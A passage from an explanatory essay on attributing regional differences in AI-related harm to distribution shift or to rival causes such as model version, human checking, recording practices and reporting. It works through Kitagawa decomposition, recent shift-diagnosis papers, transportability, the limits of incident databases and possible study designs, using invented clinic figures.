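The product itself may differ between places. Even the same version can behave differently with a different alarm threshold or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a language model). In Jang's model of robotaxi crashes, the estimated spread between software versions is almost three times the spread between cities (1.02 against 0.38 on a logarithmic scale). But Waymo's city totals don't give miles by version, so some of that spread may exist only because one version drove far more than the others.

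The people and tools around the system can matter just as much. Staff in Region A might phone back every caller the tool tells to wait. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders but gives generic advice when request limits block the lookup. If that happened more often in one country, the answers there would be worse even if customers everywhere asked the same questions.

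The same error can also do more damage in one place than in another. Wrongly telling someone to wait until tomorrow for care is more dangerous if the nearest hospital is three hours away. And one region may report a larger share of its harms than another.

Differences in how places use a tool are only sometimes distribution shift. If the developers tested the tool only on adults and Region B's clinics use it for children, that use is a distribution shift. If they tested it on both and found more errors with children, a region that uses it for more children will have more harm, but at a rate the developers could have predicted.

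### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two rates into two parts. One part comes from differences in the mix of cases, and the other from different rates among cases of the same kind. Here are invented figures for the clinic tool, with calls sorted into easy and hard.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy calls | 90% | 50% |
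| Hard calls | 10% | 50% |
| Harms per 1,000 easy calls | 1 | 1 |
| Harms per 1,000 hard calls | 10 | 14 |
| Harms per 1,000 calls overall | 1.9 | 7.5 |

The gap is 5.6 harms per 1,000 calls. Kitagawa's formulas for the two parts are:

**part from the mix = sum over kinds of call of (share in B − share in A) × average of the two harm rates**

**part from results on the same kind of call = sum over kinds of call of (harm rate in B − harm rate in A) × average of the two shares**

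The different mix of calls accounts for 4.4 of the gap (−0.4 × 1 for easy calls plus 0.4 × 12 for hard calls). Different results on the same kind of call account for the other 1.2, all from hard calls (4 × 0.3). Most of the gap therefore comes from Region B's larger share of hard calls.

The remaining 1.2 could be concept shift, but it could also come from an older version, weaker checking or anything else that makes hard calls go worse in Region B. It could even come from the mix, if "hard" is too broad a category. Suppose there are two grades of hard call, with 8 and 20 harms per 1,000 in both regions. If the worse grade makes up a sixth of hard calls in Region A and half of them in Region B, the overall rates for hard calls are exactly 10 and 14. An analyst who separated the two grades would attribute the whole 5.6 to the mix.

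Unequal reporting distorts both parts, as the same figures show.

| Harms reported | Recorded gap | From the mix | From results on the same kind of call |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in both regions | 5.60 | 4.40 | 1.20 |
| Half in both regions | 2.80 | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| All in A, half in B | 1.85 | 3.10 | −1.25 |

If both regions report half of their harms, each part of the gap shrinks by half but its share of the gap stays the same. If only Region B under-reports, the figure in the last column is negative, so Region B looks better than Region A at handling similar calls when it is actually worse.

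### Splitting a model's loss of accuracy

Real inputs have dozens of features, and some kinds of input occur in only one place. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing results on the inputs that both places share:

1. Train a classifier to guess which place each input came from.
2. Give more weight to inputs from A that look as if they could have come from B, and the reverse. Both sets then approximate the same shared mix.
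3. Measure the model's average error in each place, on its own mix and on the shared mix.
4. Split the gap into three differences.

**gap = (A on shared mix − A on own mix) + (B on shared mix − A on shared mix) + (B on own mix − B on shared mix)**

The middle difference measures a change in P(Y given X), and the other two measure changes in the mix of inputs. The method needs inputs with known outcomes from both places, but fewer from the new place than training a new model there would take.

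In one test, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where the researchers had trained it, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y given X). The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they trained a new model that included it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The unrecorded difference in education had looked like a difference in how people's circumstances relate to their work, much as the two grades of hard call could look like worse handling.

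The diagnosis can also suggest a remedy. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under had an accuracy of 66% on the general population, and the method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to kinds of people who were rare in the training data. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were only over-represented in the training data, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

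Zhang and colleagues can divide a loss of accuracy among more than two causes, but each cause's share depends on the order in which the causes change. In the clinic example, changing the mix first gives 3.6 for the mix and 2.0 for results on similar calls. Changing the results first gives 5.2 for the mix and 0.4 for results. Averaging the two orders gives 4.4 and 1.2, which is Kitagawa's answer. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average over every possible order for any number of causes.

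The method needs a correct diagram of which variables affect which others and data on all of those variables. Every kind of input in the new place must also occur in the original one. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which they trained on Midwestern hospitals and applied to Southern ones. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age was one cause of the increase in error. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase to age, and adding older Midwestern patients to the training data shrank the increase by 36.6%.

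*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of people for whom a model's performance falls more than the average shows. A model trained on Nebraskan census data predicted who has public health insurance. In Louisiana its accuracy was 13.7% lower overall, but 19.4% lower in a group that made up about half of the population. Updating the model for only that group raised its overall AUROC in Louisiana from 0.69 to 0.75. This was slightly better than retraining it for everyone (0.73), though the confidence intervals overlap.

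Singh and colleagues separate the two types of shift by changing the mix first and then P(Y given X). The three approaches give different answers for the clinic example.

| Approach | From the mix | From results on the same kind of call |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders (Kitagawa, Shapley) | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Shared mix | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Mix first | 3.6 | 2.0 |

In all three approaches, the mix accounts for most of the gap, but its share ranges from 64% to 85%. An analyst should therefore choose the approach before seeing the results, or report several.

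### When the recording differs

Places may record the same facts differently, which can look just like distribution shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a fictional example of two hospitals whose monitors produce different data for the same patient.

Singh and colleagues trained a model at an academic hospital to predict which patients would return unexpectedly, then applied it to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in one large group. Their method flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After they corrected this discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

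Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much a wrong assumption about the source of a change can distort estimates of a model's performance. Their model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one test customers really did listen less, and in another a simulated software fault recorded zero activity for half of them. A common method that assumes the customers have changed estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01 when customers listened less and 0.16 under the software fault. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.09 under the fault. A method that assumes a recording fault had an error of 0.41 when customers listened less and 0.05 under the fault.

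Leest and colleagues propose using software logs to find out which faults occurred, reproducing those faults in older data with known outcomes, and reweighting that data to match current customers. This generally gave better estimates than either adjustment alone. But the researchers simulated the faults in these tests and mostly assumed that engineers would identify them all. In a twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp deterioration in week eight, when cancellations nearly doubled.

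The people who judge outcomes can also differ between places. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline damaged areas in brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis. When they trained a model on one expert's outlines and tested it against another's, differences in how the experts outlined the damage accounted for an average performance loss of 7.4%, and differences in the images for 1.6%. When they tested it on scans from a new centre, the images accounted for 6.5% and the outlining for 2.6%. These averages are rough, since the results for the main cause in each test varied by about 9 percentage points either way. But they show that a model can appear to fail in a new hospital because the experts there outline the damage differently.

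Unrecorded differences are a particular problem for methods that identify causes by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a credit-scoring model's decline, then tests for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining decline to decay of the model itself. A recording fault or a missing variable could also account for some of that remaining decline.

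### What recent work finds across regions and years

WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, brought together datasets with real distribution shifts, such as tumour slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) did the same for data in tables, including credit and medical records.

The kind of shift seems to depend on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), images mostly undergo covariate shift, because people label them consistently, whereas tables often undergo concept shift, because they leave out variables that matter. This fits the missing education data in Maryland and Zhang and colleagues' finding that differences in the images accounted for most of the accuracy lost between five hospitals' tumour slides. But images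 can also undergo concept shift when people label them inconsistently, as with the brain-scan outlines.

Language models can give worse responses to prompts from regions they weren't trained on. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on one set of users' prompts with models trained on prompts like those in the test. Models trained on prompts from another region gave the worse response in 88% of comparisons, and models trained on prompts from another user group did so in 87%. These percentages measure how often a response was worse, not how much worse it was, and a worse response may do no harm.

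Performance also declines with time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models best predict text from about the same year as their training data, and that their predictions worsen faster on later text than on earlier text. In *Drift Happens* (2026), the image models that did best on yearbook photos from the period they were trained on lost the most accuracy on later ones, nearly 14 percentage points. The decline can be slow, though. In *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), a model for satellite images stayed acceptable for about five years on average.

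A large distribution shift doesn't always hurt performance. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) tested two general-purpose forecasting models on traffic data without retraining them. In seven of nine settings, they did as well or better after the shift. Off-peak hours differed most from the standard data, but the forecasts improved. In San Diego, weekends differed least and caused the worst failure over time. Across all the tests, larger shifts tended to go with smaller losses (a rank correlation of −0.51). So even if Region B's inputs are unusual, that isn't enough to explain the harm there.

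### Carrying a result to another place

Transportability is the question of when a result from one place also holds in another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory, which uses causal diagrams to mark the mechanisms that may differ between the two places. Researchers can use the diagram to work out which results they can carry over and which they have to measure again.

In the simplest case, an analyst uses standardisation, applying Region A's harm rates to Region B's mix of calls, much as Waymo's benchmark applies human crash rates to the mix of streets its cars use. With the clinic figures, the prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5 harms per 1,000 calls. The actual rate is 7.5, because hard calls go worse in Region B. The prediction would be right only under these assumptions:

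- A call of a given kind is equally likely to lead to harm in both regions, so the analyst has recorded every feature that affects harm and differs between them.
- Every kind of call in Region B also occurs in Region A.
- Both regions record calls and harms in the same way.
- Both use the same version, settings and human checks.

The first assumption often fails even when researchers try to keep everything else the same. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same social science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. It used one site's results to predict another's, after adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political views. The 95% prediction intervals contained the other site's result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than intervals calculated as if the sites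 did not differ. The paper also cites research on welfare-to-work programmes in which such traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

With suitably standardised measures, the unexplained difference between two sites was usually no larger than the difference in their recorded traits. Jin and colleagues used the difference in recorded traits as a rough upper limit on the unexplained difference, and got prediction intervals that were reliable without being extremely wide. They warn that this limit may hold only where sites are trying to follow the same procedure. It may not transfer to AI performance either, since the San Diego weekends had the smallest measured shift in their dataset but the worst failure over time.

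### What incident records leave out

Incident databases leave out harmless uses, so they can show what share of harms involved hard calls but not how often hard calls led to harm. In the clinic example, hard calls account for 53% of the harms in Region A and 93% in Region B. Region B could also have reached 93% with Region A's mix of calls if it had 126 harms per 1,000 hard calls instead of 14. The incident records would look the same whether the difference between regions came mostly from the mix of calls or from much worse results on similar calls.

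| What the methods need | What a public incident record usually contains |
|---|---|
| Inputs from a sample of all uses | A description of one harmful event |
| Outcomes of harmless uses | Nothing |
| Model version and settings | A product name |
| Who checked the output, and how | At most, a detail from a news story |
| The place where the system received the input | A country, which may be the victim's or the developer's |
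| The same definition of harm everywhere | A definition that varies by database and sometimes by year |

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to see activity logs. For harmful events, these logs would fill in the version, settings and inputs, and could show, for instance, that a blocked lookup caused a bad answer. To compare places, investigators would also need the logs of a random sample of uses that went well.

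### Studies that could separate shift from its rivals

The most direct design is to run one frozen version of a system at many sites, as the replication projects did with their experiments. Every site would use the same settings and rules for human checking. A single team would judge a random sample of uses from each site, without knowing which site they came from. Any remaining difference between sites would have to come from local inputs, local outcomes or chance. The test of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems came close to this design, but each system had first tuned the model to its own patients.

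Researchers can also replay inputs from one place through another place's system. This is like asking a chatbot about the same voting rule in two languages, but the inputs come from real use. The table gives invented error rates for the clinic tool, measured in harmful recommendations per 1,000 calls.

| | Region A's version and settings | Region B's version and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from Region A | 2 | 4 |
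| Calls from Region B | 6 | 12 |

In everyday use, Region A has 2 errors per 1,000 calls and Region B has 12. In the replay, Region B's calls had three times the error rate of Region A's under either set-up, and Region B's version and settings had twice the error rate of Region A's on either set of calls. Distribution shift therefore explains only part of the sixfold gap. Sorting the replayed calls by type would show how much of the threefold difference comes from the mix of call types.

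A replay works best when the system gives a single answer. In a long conversation, a different reply from the chatbot would have led the user to write something else, so the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. A replay also shows the system's errors rather than any injuries they caused, and researchers may need consent from the people whose records they use.

When researchers have data only on recorded harms, a staggered release lets them compare an update's effect in two regions. Suppose clinics in both regions receive an update on randomly chosen dates. In Region A, clinics with the update record 3 harms per 1,000 calls and those still waiting record 2. In Region B, the figures are 4 and 1. The update has multiplied harm by 1.5 in Region A and by 4 in Region B. If Region B's clinics report only half of their harms, both figures are too low, but the ratio is still 4.

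The different ratios suggest that the update works less well in Region B's conditions, but weaker human checking there could produce the same difference by letting more of the new errors through. Replaying Region B's calls through the old and new versions would help distinguish the two explanations. The ratios are also reliable only if the update doesn't change reporting. If staff in Region B have heard that the new version is dangerous, they may start to report harms they would previously have ignored.
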